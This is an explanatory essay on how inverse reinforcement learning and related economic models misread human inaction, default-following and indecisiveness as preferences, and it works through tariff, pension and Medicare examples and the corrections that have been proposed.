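# What inverse reinforcement learning should infer from human inaction and postponement

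## What does a standard reward learner conclude when a person does nothing?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that work out what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal, written as a numerical reward, and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible, whereas IRL starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem under this name in 1998, although control engineers had worked on essentially the same problem since the 1960s. Economists use closely related models, called dynamic discrete choice models, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) covers both. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026)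 lists uses in robotics, Google Maps navigation and self-driving cars.

Part of the interest comes from AI safety. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so researchers would like machines to learn it by watching people. A reward learner is any algorithm that infers a person's goals from their behaviour, and IRL is the main family of these algorithms.

Much human behaviour consists of not doing things. People leave forms unsigned, stay with their current supplier, and say nothing while software acts for them. Standard IRL applies the same formula to inaction as to any other behaviour, so it can treat inaction as surprisingly strong evidence about what the person wants.

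### From behaviour to reward

A person has an unsigned form on their desk that would switch the household to a different electricity tariff. IRL models this situation as a Markov decision process, which has states (form unsigned, form signed), actions available in each state, probabilities that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for every action in every state. The person takes one action per time step. The analyst usually knows everything except the reward.

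Under exponential discounting, a reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 per day, a reward ten days off keeps about 90 percent of its weight. Most IRL work assumes this form of discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that it is the only form under which the passage of time alone never reverses someone's ranking of two plans.

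The value of an action, usually written Q, is the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking it now and behaving optimally afterwards. A perfect optimiser would always take the action with the highest value. Real people don't, so IRL adds noise through the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

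P(a in state s) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) ÷ [sum of exp(β·Q(s,a′)) over all available actions a′]

The number β measures how closely choices track values. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best action. With β at 1 and two actions whose values differ by one unit, the person takes the better one 73 percent of the time. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls this the most popular model of noisy choice in reward inference.

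The learner then applies ordinary Bayesian inference. It starts with a prior, the probability of each candidate reward before any data. For each candidate it computes the likelihood, the probability that a person with that reward would have behaved as recorded. Bajgar and colleagues give the standard version, the product of the softmax probabilities of all the recorded actions. The learner multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate reward given the recorded behaviour.

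More data will not always reveal a person's rewards. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it, and rewards in general are not identifiable. Under the softmax rule, only differences in value affect behaviour, so adding five units to every option in a state changes nothing an observer could see. Doubling all rewards while halving β also changes nothing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given way of behaving is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They show that it helps to observe the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Someone who leaves a form alone for ten days provides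 almost no such variation, because each observation is of the same choice in the same state.

IRL models a person acting alone while a machine observes, whereas an assistance game includes both as players. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined it as a two-player game in which person and machine share the person's reward, which only the person knows. The machine has to infer the reward while acting on it, and the person has a reason to teach. An AI system in the machine's position is called an assistance agent. Early work allowed for about ten possible goals, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised that to roughly 10^400. Under this definition, how far the machine should change its beliefs after any action depends on the person's entire policy, meaning what they would have done in each situation under each possible goal (*Corrigible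 Assistance in One Round*, 2026). The same applies to inaction, so a day of doing nothing is informative only to the extent that the person would have done something else if their goals had been different.

### Waiting as a choice

A Markov decision process requires an action at every step, so a modeller who wants to represent a person doing nothing adds a wait action, which the learner treats like any other action. If the person waits, the softmax rule raises the probability of rewards under which waiting has a high value and lowers the probability of rewards under which signing has a high value.

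Suppose signing the tariff form brings a one-off net benefit V (the savings minus the bother) and each day without signing brings nothing. Signing today is worth V, and signing tomorrow is worth γV. If V is positive, signing today is better than signing on any later day. An optimal person who discounts exponentially and whose circumstances do not change will therefore sign at once or never. The standard model cannot represent someone who sincerely intends, every day for ten days, to sign the next day.

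If V is negative, the best plan is never to sign, which is worth zero, so signing is worse than waiting by the full size of V. With V at plus one and γ at 0.99 a day, waiting is worth only 0.01 less than signing, so a softmax chooser waits on nearly half of all days even though signing is worthwhile. With V at minus one, the same chooser waits on 73 percent of days. A run of waiting therefore barely distinguishes a task the person values from one they are neutral about, but it is strong evidence that they dislike the task.

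*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this reading well beyond forms and tariffs by treating many kinds of human behaviour as choices from an unstated set of options. For example, someone who can switch a robot off can either press the button or do nothing, and both choices carry information about the reward.

### Ten days or 240 hours

Suppose the form stays unsigned for ten days. With β set to 1, we can compare the hypothesis that signing and waiting are equally good with the hypothesis that signing is worth one unit less than waiting.

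If signing and waiting are equally good, the person waits with probability 0.5 at each step. If signing is worth one unit less than waiting, that probability is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.731. Each recorded wait multiplies the odds that signing is worth one unit less, rather than the same, by 0.731/0.5, or about 1.46. Ten daily entries multiply those odds by 1.46^10, or about 45.

If the log records hourly instead, the same ten days contain 240 waits, and the odds become 1.46 to the power of 240, or about 4 × 10^39 to 1, even though the person and the form are unchanged. A designer who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 that signing and waiting were equally good would still favor that view after the daily log, at about 22 to 1. After the hourly log, the designer's prior would hardly matter.

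The hourly calculation keeps the gap at a full unit per step because that follows from the standard formula. If signing carries a one-off penalty of one unit and a plan of never signing is worth zero, the gap is one unit whether a step lasts a day or a second. A stronger assumed dislike of signing always fits a record of unbroken waiting better, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

The problem comes from assuming, as Bajgar and colleagues explicitly do, that a person's actions are independent of each other given their values. In the economists' version of the softmax rule, the person's tastes receive a new random shock at every decision. An hourly log then implies 240 separate reconsiderations, each with a new chance of signing, and a neutral person would be very unlikely to decline every time. But a person who put the form in a drawer on Monday morning never reconsidered signing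 it. *AssistanceZero* makes a related simplification, in which the human's choice depends on the current state and goal but not on the history, so it treats the tenth day of waiting exactly like the first.

Analysts often assume by default that people make decisions at the same interval at which the data were sampled. Blevins (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games*, describes this as standard practice in economics and notes that it records passive continuation as an active decision. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had forced irregular patient records onto a fixed schedule. One way of doing so turns a single two-hour infusion into twelve ten-minute decisions. In their simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes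 patients, models trained on records averaged into four-hour blocks performed up to 60 percent worse than models trained on the original timings. Splitting single treatments into repeated decisions also reduced performance. The trial tested systems that learn to treat patients, not systems that infer what doctors want, so it shows that a wrong decision interval hurts performance in treatment but does not measure the effect on an inferred reward.

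### Changing the clock

One repair is to scale the gap to the length of the step, so that one unit per day becomes 1/24 of a unit per hour. That makes sense when waiting has a running benefit, such as an hour's freedom from paperwork. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that learning updates scaled in proportion to the step converge to a continuous-time limit, while updates that shrink more slowly than the step can diverge almost immediately. For the tariff form, scaling lowers the hourly odds to about 141 to 1, and they never exceed 148 to 1 however fine the log becomes.

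The odds between the two hypotheses are reasonable, but both describe human behavior poorly. With hourly steps and a tiny difference in value between signing and waiting, each hour's choice is close to a coin toss, so the model predicts that the person would sign within a few hours. Both hypotheses give the actual record a probability below one in 10^70.

A continuous-time rate model goes further by separating how often a person considers the matter from what they decide when they do. In Blevins's version, occasions to decide arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and the softmax rule applies only on those occasions. If p is the probability of signing on each occasion, the probability of no signature in ten days is exp(−10 × λ × p), which does not depend on the logging interval.

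| Treatment of the ten days | Odds for "one unit less", daily log | Odds, hourly log |
|---|---|---|
| Same gap at every step | 45 to 1 | 4 × 10^39 to 1 |
| Gap scaled to step length | 45 to 1 | 141 to 1 |
| Rate model, one occasion a day on average | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Rate model, one occasion every ten days | 1.3 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

The strength of the evidence now depends on how often the person thought about the form. If they did think about it every hour, the rate model also gives odds of around 10^24 to 1, which is arguably correct.

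Real data suggest that the assumed decision rate matters. Blevins re-examined monthly records for 162 buses from a company whose manager had to decide when to replace engines. Assuming one decision a month on average gave an estimated mileage cost of −0.533. When Blevins estimated the rate from the data, it came out at 0.032 decisions a month, or roughly one every two and a half years, and the mileage cost more than doubled in size, to −1.257. A statistical test firmly rejected the monthly rate. Under that rate, the manager seemed to care less than half as much about worn engines, because the many months without a replacement had to be explained by preference. Coarse records did little harm in themselves. In simulations with large samples, Blevins recovered the true costs closely even from snapshots taken eight months apart, so long as the decision rate was free to vary.

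The bus data contained engine replacements at many different mileages. A single unsigned form offers no such variation, so the rate model cannot separate λ, how often the person considers the form, from p, the chance of signing each time. The probability of the record depends only on their product. The chance of leaving the form unsigned for ten days is 0.30 both for a person who thinks about it daily and finds signing two units worse than waiting, and for a person who thinks about it weekly and finds signing 1.6 units better. Blevins shows that, without extra restrictions, even a perfect continuous record cannot identify how often a decision-maker looked and chose to carry on as before. The model also assumes that carrying on has an immediate payoff of zero, so it cannot show whether someone enjoys putting things off.

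Another approach is to record only the moments when behaviour changes. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) fits a model to the times at which a person switches from one action to another, so a long wait does not count as hundreds of decisions. But it assumes the reward is already known and infers how the person discounts the future. Such a method also has no data to fit when a person never switches.

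Mistakes of this kind can make the inferred reward much less accurate. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various systematic biases and ran reward inference on their behaviour. A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Getting the type of bias right often helped a great deal, even when its strength was wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Neither work simulated someone who simply forgot about a form, but the softmax rule with a wait action describes that person no better than the noise model describes the biased people in the simulations.

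### Six situations behind one record

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn that when a bias repeatedly keeps someone from choosing what they prefer, a learner may conclude that the person does not prefer it. Bias is only one possible reason the form is still on the desk, and at least six situations would leave the same log.

- The person never noticed the form. A learner would record a dislike of a tariff they have never considered.
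- The person is still deliberating, with half the price comparison done. A learner would take an unfinished calculation for a verdict against switching.
- The person looked at several tariffs and chose none of them for now, which psychologists call choice deferral. A learner would mark down every tariff on the list, when the obstacle may be that the person cannot rank them against each other.
- The person accepted the default, the tariff they keep if they do nothing. A learner would credit the old tariff with merits that may belong only to its position, since the same person might have stayed just as readily with the new one.
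- The person fully intends to sign and keeps postponing it, perhaps through present bias, the extra weight people give to costs and benefits that fall now. A learner would decide that they do not want the cheaper tariff, and an assistance agent built on it would stop offering help with something they want done.
- The person knows that an assistance agent is about to make the switch and is letting it proceed. A learner would conclude that they oppose the switch they are counting on.

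Deliberation does have a specialised treatment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an analyst who sees which option people finally choose, across environments with different penalties for stopping to decide, but never sees how long they took. The analyst infers nothing from the time spent thinking, not even rejection, so a person who is still thinking on day ten contributes no data.

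When another agent is acting, even the direction of the inference depends on which options the learner assumes the person had. If the options were to sign or to wait, ten days of inaction favour "signing is one unit worse" over "equally good" by 45 to 1. If the options were instead to stop the agent or let it carry on, the same formula and ten days favour "stopping it is one unit worse" by 45 to 1, which is evidence for the switch. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may assume the wrong options, because nobody observes an implicit set of options.

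## What does staying with a default reveal?

A household that never signs the form to switch tariffs keeps its old tariff, and might have kept the cheaper one just as readily if that had been the default. Staying requires no thought, so it is weak evidence of what the household wants.

Leaving a default takes more effort than staying with it, because someone has to notice the choice, form a view and act on it. Few people go to that trouble for an option they like less. Suppose a fraction *a* of people look at the options and take the one they prefer, while everyone else does nothing. People who prefer the default always stay, while those who prefer the alternative stay with probability 1 − *a*. Seeing someone stay therefore multiplies the odds that they prefer the default by 1/(1 − *a*), which is 4 if three-quarters of people look and only 1.5 if a third do. In this simple model, anyone who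 leaves must prefer the alternative, however small *a* is. Real people sometimes tick the wrong box, so in practice leaving is strong evidence of that preference but not quite proof.

As with the single unsigned form, a learner that has seen only one default cannot separate how many people look from what they prefer. If 35 percent leave the default, perhaps everyone looked and 35 percent preferred the alternative, or perhaps only 35 percent looked and all of them preferred it.

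### Comparing two defaults

Observing the same choice under a second default helps separate people's preferences from the default's influence. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) study choices that change with a "frame", a feature of the situation that should not matter. Their main example is which option is the default. In their illustration, an internet company wants to use customers' data to target advertising, and 40 percent of customers share their data when they must opt in, compared with 65 percent when they must opt out. Inferring preferences directly from these choices gives two incompatible answers about how many customers want to share their data.

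Goldin and Reck get further with four assumptions:

- Frame separability: what a customer wants does not depend on which option is the default. This fails if customers take the default as advice, for instance as a sign that sharing is harmless.
- Frame exogeneity: the customers who face one default would, on the whole, choose just as the others do if they swapped places. Assigning defaults at random guarantees it.
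- The consistency principle: a customer who would choose the same option under both defaults really does prefer that option. Such a customer is a consistent chooser.
- Frame monotonicity: if the default changes someone's choice at all, it pulls them towards itself. This fails if some contrarian customers share their data only when sharing is not the default.

When sharing is the default, 35 percent of customers refuse. By monotonicity, anyone who refuses when sharing is the default would also refuse when it isn't, so 35 percent of customers are consistent refusers. By the same reasoning, the 40 percent who opt in when sharing isn't the default are consistent sharers. Together, these consistent choosers make up 75 percent of customers, and 40/75 of them, or 53 percent, prefer sharing. The company can calculate this without observing anyone twice, but it doesn't learn which individuals would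 have gone along with either default.

The other 25 percent keep whatever setting is the default, and the four assumptions don't determine what they prefer. If they all prefer privacy, 40 percent of the whole population prefers sharing; if they all prefer sharing, 65 percent does. To apply the 53 percent figure to everyone, the analyst must also assume that susceptibility to defaults is unrelated to preference. Under that assumption, a customer who leaves sharing switched on has about an 82 percent chance of preferring it, which is more than 53 percent but far below the near-certainty that an opt-in would give.

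Without monotonicity, many of these conclusions no longer hold. A contrarian counts as a consistent sharer under one default and as a consistent refuser under the other. Equal proportions of contrarians face each default, so they pull the estimate towards one half. The 53 percent is then only a lower limit for the consistent choosers, and the range for the whole population widens from 40–65 percent to 5–100 percent. Goldin and Reck show that a majority could even choose one option under both defaults while a majority prefers the other.

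### Who the consistent choosers are

Goldin and Reck applied the method to about 9,900 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998 the firm stopped asking new employees to opt in to its pension plan and began enrolling them automatically. Enrolment was 49.1 percent among people hired under the old rule and 85.9 percent among those hired under the new one. So 63.2 percent were consistent choosers, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to enrol. The estimate for all employees depends on how much the analyst is willing to assume:

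| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer enrolling |
|---|---|
| The first three only | at least 35% |
| All four | 49% to 86% |
| All four, and preference for enrolling goes with consistency | 49% to 78% |
| All four, and consistency is unrelated to preference among people of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| All four, and people leave the default only when the stakes exceed a cost | 69% |

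The bottom two rows are below 77.7 percent because the consistent choosers were not typical. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. Depending on the method, 56 to 71 percent of employees who followed the default preferred to enrol. A learner that used only active choosers' decisions would have attributed the better-paid employees' preferences to everyone.

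The method removes only the effect of the default. If someone refuses a pension under both defaults because they give too much weight to this month's pay, under the consistency principle that counts as a real preference against pensions. Among the youngest and lowest-paid employees, most consistent choosers did refuse. Goldin and Reck suggest they may have had a good reason, because employees could only keep the employer's contributions after two years, and many of these employees would have left by then. Across groups, preferences for the pension very closely tracked the share of employees still at the firm after two years. This makes the explanation plausible, but young, low-paid workers could easily be both more short-sighted and more likely to leave.

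### Three reasons for staying put

People who stay with a default may prefer it, they may find switching too much effort, or they may never have considered it. A reward learner should draw a different conclusion in each case. If a person compared the options and liked the default best, the standard reading is correct. If they compared the options but found switching too much effort, staying shows only that the gain wasn't worth that effort. (Whether the effort is itself a real loss to the person is a separate question.) If they never considered switching, staying shows nothing about how they value the options.

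People don't stay with a default only because they like it. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50 percent matching payment would have. After further experiments to test competing explanations, they attributed the effect largely to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different savings scenarios.

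Economists often express inertia in money, as the switching cost that would make staying worthwhile. For American pensions, earlier estimates ran into the thousands of dollars, because employees who fail to enrol seem to give up large tax benefits and matching payments. A learner that took such a figure literally would infer that people find pension forms extremely unpleasant. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) uses data from more than 100 American retirement plans and a representative panel of British workers, and finds that a switching cost of about $250 is enough to explain the inertia.

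The difference lies in what happens after the period of inaction. Suppose not enrolling this year costs a worker $2,000 in benefits. If the money is gone for good, only a switching cost of at least $2,000 can explain the delay. If the worker can recover $1,800 by contributing more later, a cost just above $200 is enough. Evidence suggests that workers do catch up. In the 2019 working-paper version, Choukhmane compared people hired at the same firms before and after a change in the default. Within three years, the median total contributions of workers hired without automatic enrollment had caught up with those of workers hired with it. The British data show the same offsetting among workers whose previous employer had enrolled them automatically. They were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the pension plan at their next employer if they had to opt in.

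Choukhmane estimated the cost by fitting a model of saving over a working life to 34 of the American plans, using employees hired in the year before and the year after automatic enrolment began. At 86 other plans, firms had raised a default contribution that was already above zero, and participation fell. A switching cost can explain this, because a worker may put up with a 3 percent contribution they don't much want, but a higher one can make the form worth filling in, and they may then choose zero. Theories in which people anchor on the default or treat it as a reference point for losses predict the opposite effect on participation.

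The $250 is still an estimate from a model in which every worker faces the same cost each time they change their contribution. It also combines the paperwork with the effort of paying attention and working out what to choose.

### Inattention and the cost of switching

Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2021), in *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, distinguish between inattention and switching costs as reasons people stay with a default. Medicare Part D is the American prescription drug insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. Members can choose among roughly 50 private plans every autumn, and those who do nothing normally keep their plan. Only about one in ten switches each year, although prices and people's drug needs keep changing.

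Heiss and colleagues model the choice in two stages. A person first either pays attention or doesn't, and only those who do compare plans. Attention isn't recorded, so the researchers infer it in two ways. The first relies on different information mattering at each stage. Insurers must write to members about changes to their own plan, so a premium increase can prompt someone to look around. The prices of rival plans can only affect people who are already looking. The second uses the 3.4 percent of people who had no default plan, nearly all of them newcomers to the programme. They had to choose, so their choices show how people weigh up plans when inattention is impossible. This assumes that newcomers have the same tastes as established members who are equally able and willing to choose carefully, which Heiss and colleagues defend but cannot test directly.

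The 2019 discussion-paper version fitted the model to 234,455 choices by 100,000 people. On average, someone with a default plan had a 32 percent chance of paying attention in a given year. A $100 rise in their own plan's premium increased that chance by about 10 percentage points. A new diagnosis that called for expensive drugs, and so might have made a different plan better, had no clear effect. When all inertia was attributed to switching costs, the estimated costs averaged more than $1,000. Adding the attention stage lowered the average to about $660, still more than the average annual premium of $550. Estimated switching costs ranged from close to zero for the most careful choosers to very large for the least careful.

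The people who stayed did not look especially satisfied either. They overspent by more than the people who switched, measured against the cheapest plan for the drugs they took. Switchers saved an average of about $180 a year by moving.

Attention also affects how much a learner can conclude from years of staying. In the simple model from the start of this section, everyone who looks picks their favourite. If a person has a 32 percent chance of looking each year and the options remain the same, five years of staying multiply the odds that they prefer the default by about 7. But the median chance was 12 percent for the least careful tenth of people and above 50 percent for the most careful tenth. Five years of staying multiply the odds by just 1.9 when the yearly chance is 12 percent, compared with 32 when it is 50 percent.

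### When opting out takes one page

If the effort of switching were the main cause of inertia, defaults should lose most of their effect when switching is easy. Germany provided a good test in 2013, when it began automatically enrolling people in "mini-jobs" (very low-paid employment) in the public pension system. Workers could opt out with a one-page form. They had no contribution rate or investment fund to choose, and the reward for enrolling was small. Someone earning 450 euros a month paid about 210 euros a year and gained roughly 93 cents a month in later pension.

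Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026), in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, found that an opt-out default raised enrolment in the first month of a job from 6 to 29 percent. The effect shrank from 23 percentage points to about 16 after a year. Most workers opted out straight away. Since little stood in the way of opting out, they argue that inattention is the main remaining explanation for the default's effect.

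They also linked pension records to a survey of 821 workers, about a quarter of whom were wrong at least once about whether they were enrolled. The default effect was 21 points among workers who always knew, and about 20 points larger among those who did not. This fits inattention well, but it does not show that ignorance caused workers to stay with the default. The survey included the enrollment question only from 2018, often years after the job began, and people who never dealt with the form would naturally be less sure whether they were enrolled.

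This dataset also shows how the same people behaved under both defaults, which is rare. Of 10,376 workers who started mini-jobs before and after the reform, 63 percent never enrolled, 2 percent always did, 17 percent followed the default and 18 percent fitted none of these patterns. Goldin and Reck's formula, applied to the overall enrolment rates of 6 and 29 percent, gives 77 percent consistent choosers, compared with 65 percent in the direct count. The gap does not refute monotonicity, because the samples differ and the unclassified 18 percent may include people whose wishes changed between jobs as well as contrarians. But it suggests that the formula's output should be treated as an approximation when people face the two defaults years apart.

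### A default that suited almost nobody

People are less likely to stay with a bad default, but some still do. A British firm enrolled its new employees at a contribution rate of 12 percent of pay and matched only contributions above that. For most people, 12 percent was an odd place to stop, because they could save less without losing any matching money or save more and receive some. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, found that a year after joining, 25 percent of employees were still contributing exactly 12 percent. In plans with lower defaults, typically around half of employees are still at the default after a year.

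Those who stayed earned about a third less than the pattern among active choosers would predict for people contributing 12 percent. A softmax learner would conclude that low earners have an unusual preference for saving 12 percent of their pay. Beshears and colleagues found evidence that 12 percent was not especially close to what low earners wanted. Among employees who opted out, low earners chose rates further from 12 percent than high earners did, so if distance from the ideal rate were all that mattered, low earners should have opted out sooner. They conclude that low earners faced higher barriers to making an active decision, such as procrastination or a lack of financial expertise. Choukhmane's fixed cost of $250 would also deter low earners more, since it is a larger share of a small salary. Beshears and colleagues studied one firm, with no comparison group hired under a different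 default.

The same employees kept the default investment fund far more often than the default contribution rate. Two-thirds stayed in the default fund for the whole first year, and 73 percent of those had opted out of the default contribution rate. So a learner cannot label a person active or passive across all decisions, because someone may think hard about how much to save and never look at where the money is invested.

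### What a reward learner can take over

The two-stage model from Medicare carries over to reward learning with little change. If *a* is the probability that a person considers the decision, then:

P(stay) = (1 − *a*) + *a* × [softmax probability of the default]

P(leave for option x) = *a* × [softmax probability of x]

The two hypotheses for the tariff form were that signing and waiting are equally good, or that signing is one unit worse. Under the standard rule with β at 1, a single wait multiplied the odds for "one unit worse" by 1.46. With *a* at 0.32, it multiplies them by only 1.09. A signature shifts the odds towards "equally good" by a factor of 1.86 whatever *a* is, because *a* appears on both sides and cancels. The cancellation is only approximate if people pay more attention when they care more about the outcome. The learner therefore needs an estimate of how attentive people are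 to interpret staying, but not to interpret leaving. Active choices count for more than passive ones without anyone having to pick the weights by hand.

To estimate *a*, the learner needs the default to vary. A designer can randomly assign different defaults to similar users where either option is harmless, or use records from before and after a default changed. Giving one person a series of similar decisions with different defaults might also work, although Goldin and Reck caution that the order in which people see the defaults may affect their choices. Requiring an active choice would set *a* to 1, but it would take some effort and cause some annoyance.

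Making the default easier to leave also helps. Goldin and Reck extend their privacy example to a case where a change such as a simpler form makes people less susceptible to the default. There, 45 percent share when they must opt in and 50 percent when they must opt out, so 95 percent of customers are consistent choosers. Of the 20 percent who have just become consistent, only a quarter prefer sharing, a lower proportion than among the original consistent choosers. The possible share of the whole population that prefers sharing narrows from 40–65 percent to 45–50 percent. Until a learner has variation of this kind, it should keep a range of possible preferences for people who have only ever stayed with the default, rather than infer their preferences from those of people who left.

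## How can indifference be told from an inability to compare?

A household can spend a whole evening studying two tariffs, both cheaper than its current one, and still be unable to say which is better. It may judge them equally good, which is indifference. Or one may cost less while the other is greener, and the household may not know how much green electricity is worth to it, which economists call indecisiveness. An assistant can toss a coin for an indifferent household without anyone losing anything, but doing so for an indecisive household settles a question that the household cares about and has not answered.

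A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person can either rank one above the other or judge them equally good. They are incomplete if the person can do neither for some pairs. Most of economics assumes completeness, and so does any reward learner that gives each option a single number, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms underlie modern utility theory, had doubts about this assumption, as Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*.

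### Why a forced choice hides the difference

Suppose the household must repeatedly choose between the two tariffs. If it is indifferent, it may as well pick at random. If it is indecisive, it still has to pick one, and its choice may change from one time to the next. Either way, the record can show an even split, which under the softmax rule means that the two options have equal value.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, ask when random choices could come from indifference alone. Choices pass their test if there is a complete ranking for which the person sometimes picks each of the top-ranked options and never picks anything else. The softmax rule always passes because it gives every option some chance, which fits a ranking where everything ties. They regard the test as necessary but not sufficient, since someone who picks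 one option over another 99 percent of the time also passes, and it is hard to believe that this person is indifferent.

Some machine-learning work treats indifference and an inability to compare as the same state by definition. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) lets people answer that they are undecided between two items, but it assumes complete preferences and writes that answer with the symbol for indifference.

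### The small-improvement test

Suppose tariff A scores 7 for price and 3 for greenness, and tariff B scores 3 for price and 7 for greenness. A household that puts weight w on price values a tariff at w × (price score) + (1 − w) × (greenness score). With a weight of 0.5, it values both tariffs at 5, so it is indifferent. A slightly better version of A, called A+, scores 7.5 and 3.5. The household values A+ at 5.5 and chooses it over B without hesitation.

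Another household is undecided among all weights w from 0.3 to 0.7. Because the value is linear in w, only the two ends need checking.

| Tariff | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (7, 3) | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| B (3, 7) | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| A+ (7.5, 3.5) | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

This household cannot rank A and B, and it still cannot rank A+ and B, because B beats A+ by 1.1 at a weight of 0.3. It does rank A+ above A, because A+ is better at every weight. The improvement would have to exceed 1.6 on both scores for the household to prefer A+ to B, so the size of the improvement needed measures how far apart the competing weights are.

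The table also shows a way to represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. The person prefers one option to another only when every function in the set agrees, and cannot compare the options when the functions disagree. Complete preferences are the special case in which the set contains one function.

Real choices are noisy, which makes the test harder to interpret. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) assume that a torn person who has to choose draws a new weight each time. Suppose every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely. The household then picks A over B half the time and A+ over B about 66 percent of the time. A softmax learner can fit both figures perfectly with a single weight of 0.5 and a β of about 1.3, and would infer that the household is indifferent between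 A and B but sometimes makes mistakes.

Comparing A+ with A exposes the mistake. The softmax learner predicts 66 percent again, because the gap in value is still half a unit, but the torn household picks A+ every time. Benavoli and colleagues show that, in general, the apparent noise grows with the conflict between the person's utility functions and vanishes when both functions favour an option by the same amount. Indecisiveness therefore produces a triangle of choice frequencies, in which the person picks B about half the time against either A or A+ but always picks A+ over A. Ok and Tserenjigmid use the same triangle as their example of random choice that indifference cannot explain, since a person indifferent between B and each version of A would also have to be indifferent between the two versions.

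A household that misses small differences in value can also produce the triangle. If it notices only differences above one unit, it may be unable to tell one option from either of two others, yet still tell those two apart. Testing small improvements distinguishes this household from a torn one, because the torn household ranks A+ above A however slight the improvement, while this one stops doing so below its threshold.

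### Choosing only when one option is at least as good as the rest

So far the household has had to choose. Outside laboratories, people can usually leave without choosing, and that adds information. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia and found two attractive ones. He could not decide between them and left with neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there.

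Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, retells the story and builds a model on it, called maximally dominant choice. The person looks for an option that is at least as good as every other option on the menu. If there is one, the person chooses it. If not, the person defers. (Gerasimou has two companion models, in which people defer because nothing on the menu is good enough or because the menu is too complex.) The model gives a criterion for each state of mind, where an option is "acceptable" on a menu if the person would be content to choose it there:

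- Preference for A over B: on some menu with both, A is acceptable and B is not.
- Indifference: on menus with both, whenever one is acceptable, so is the other.
- Indecisiveness: on menus with both, neither is ever acceptable.

Schelling's example fits the last criterion. That criterion works only if the person is willing to take each option when it is the only one on offer. Otherwise, deferral might show dislike of the options. Gerasimou makes this willingness an axiom.

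A person who follows this rule never contradicts an earlier choice. If they choose A over B from one menu, they never choose B from another menu that includes A. But this consistency disappears if the modeller treats deferral as one more option, as a wait action does. Schelling would buy either encyclopedia if it were the only one on offer, but he bought neither when offered both. No fixed set of values fits both choices, because buying nothing would have to be worth less than each encyclopedia in the first case and more in the second.

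The softmax rule also gets the effect of adding an option backwards. If each encyclopedia is worth 2, waiting is worth 0 and β is 1, a softmax chooser waits 12 percent of the time when there is one encyclopedia and 6 percent when there are two. Under this rule, adding an option can only make waiting less likely, but for Schelling it made waiting certain. A reward learner needs a separate rule for when people defer, because a better estimate of the value of waiting will not correct this error.

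Gerasimou's model is meant for people who end up with nothing if they do not choose, but the household that leaves its form unsigned keeps its old tariff, which it can compare with the others. For that case, Gerasimou cites the economist Truman Bewley's older idea that an indecisive person keeps what they have unless something else is clearly better. Suppose the old tariff scores 4.5 for both price and greenness. Tariff A is better by 1.3 at a weight of 0.7 but worse by 0.3 at a weight of 0.3, so the torn household keeps the old tariff. A learner that assumes a single reward would have to attribute this to noise, a switching cost or a liking for the old tariff.

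### The earlier criterion

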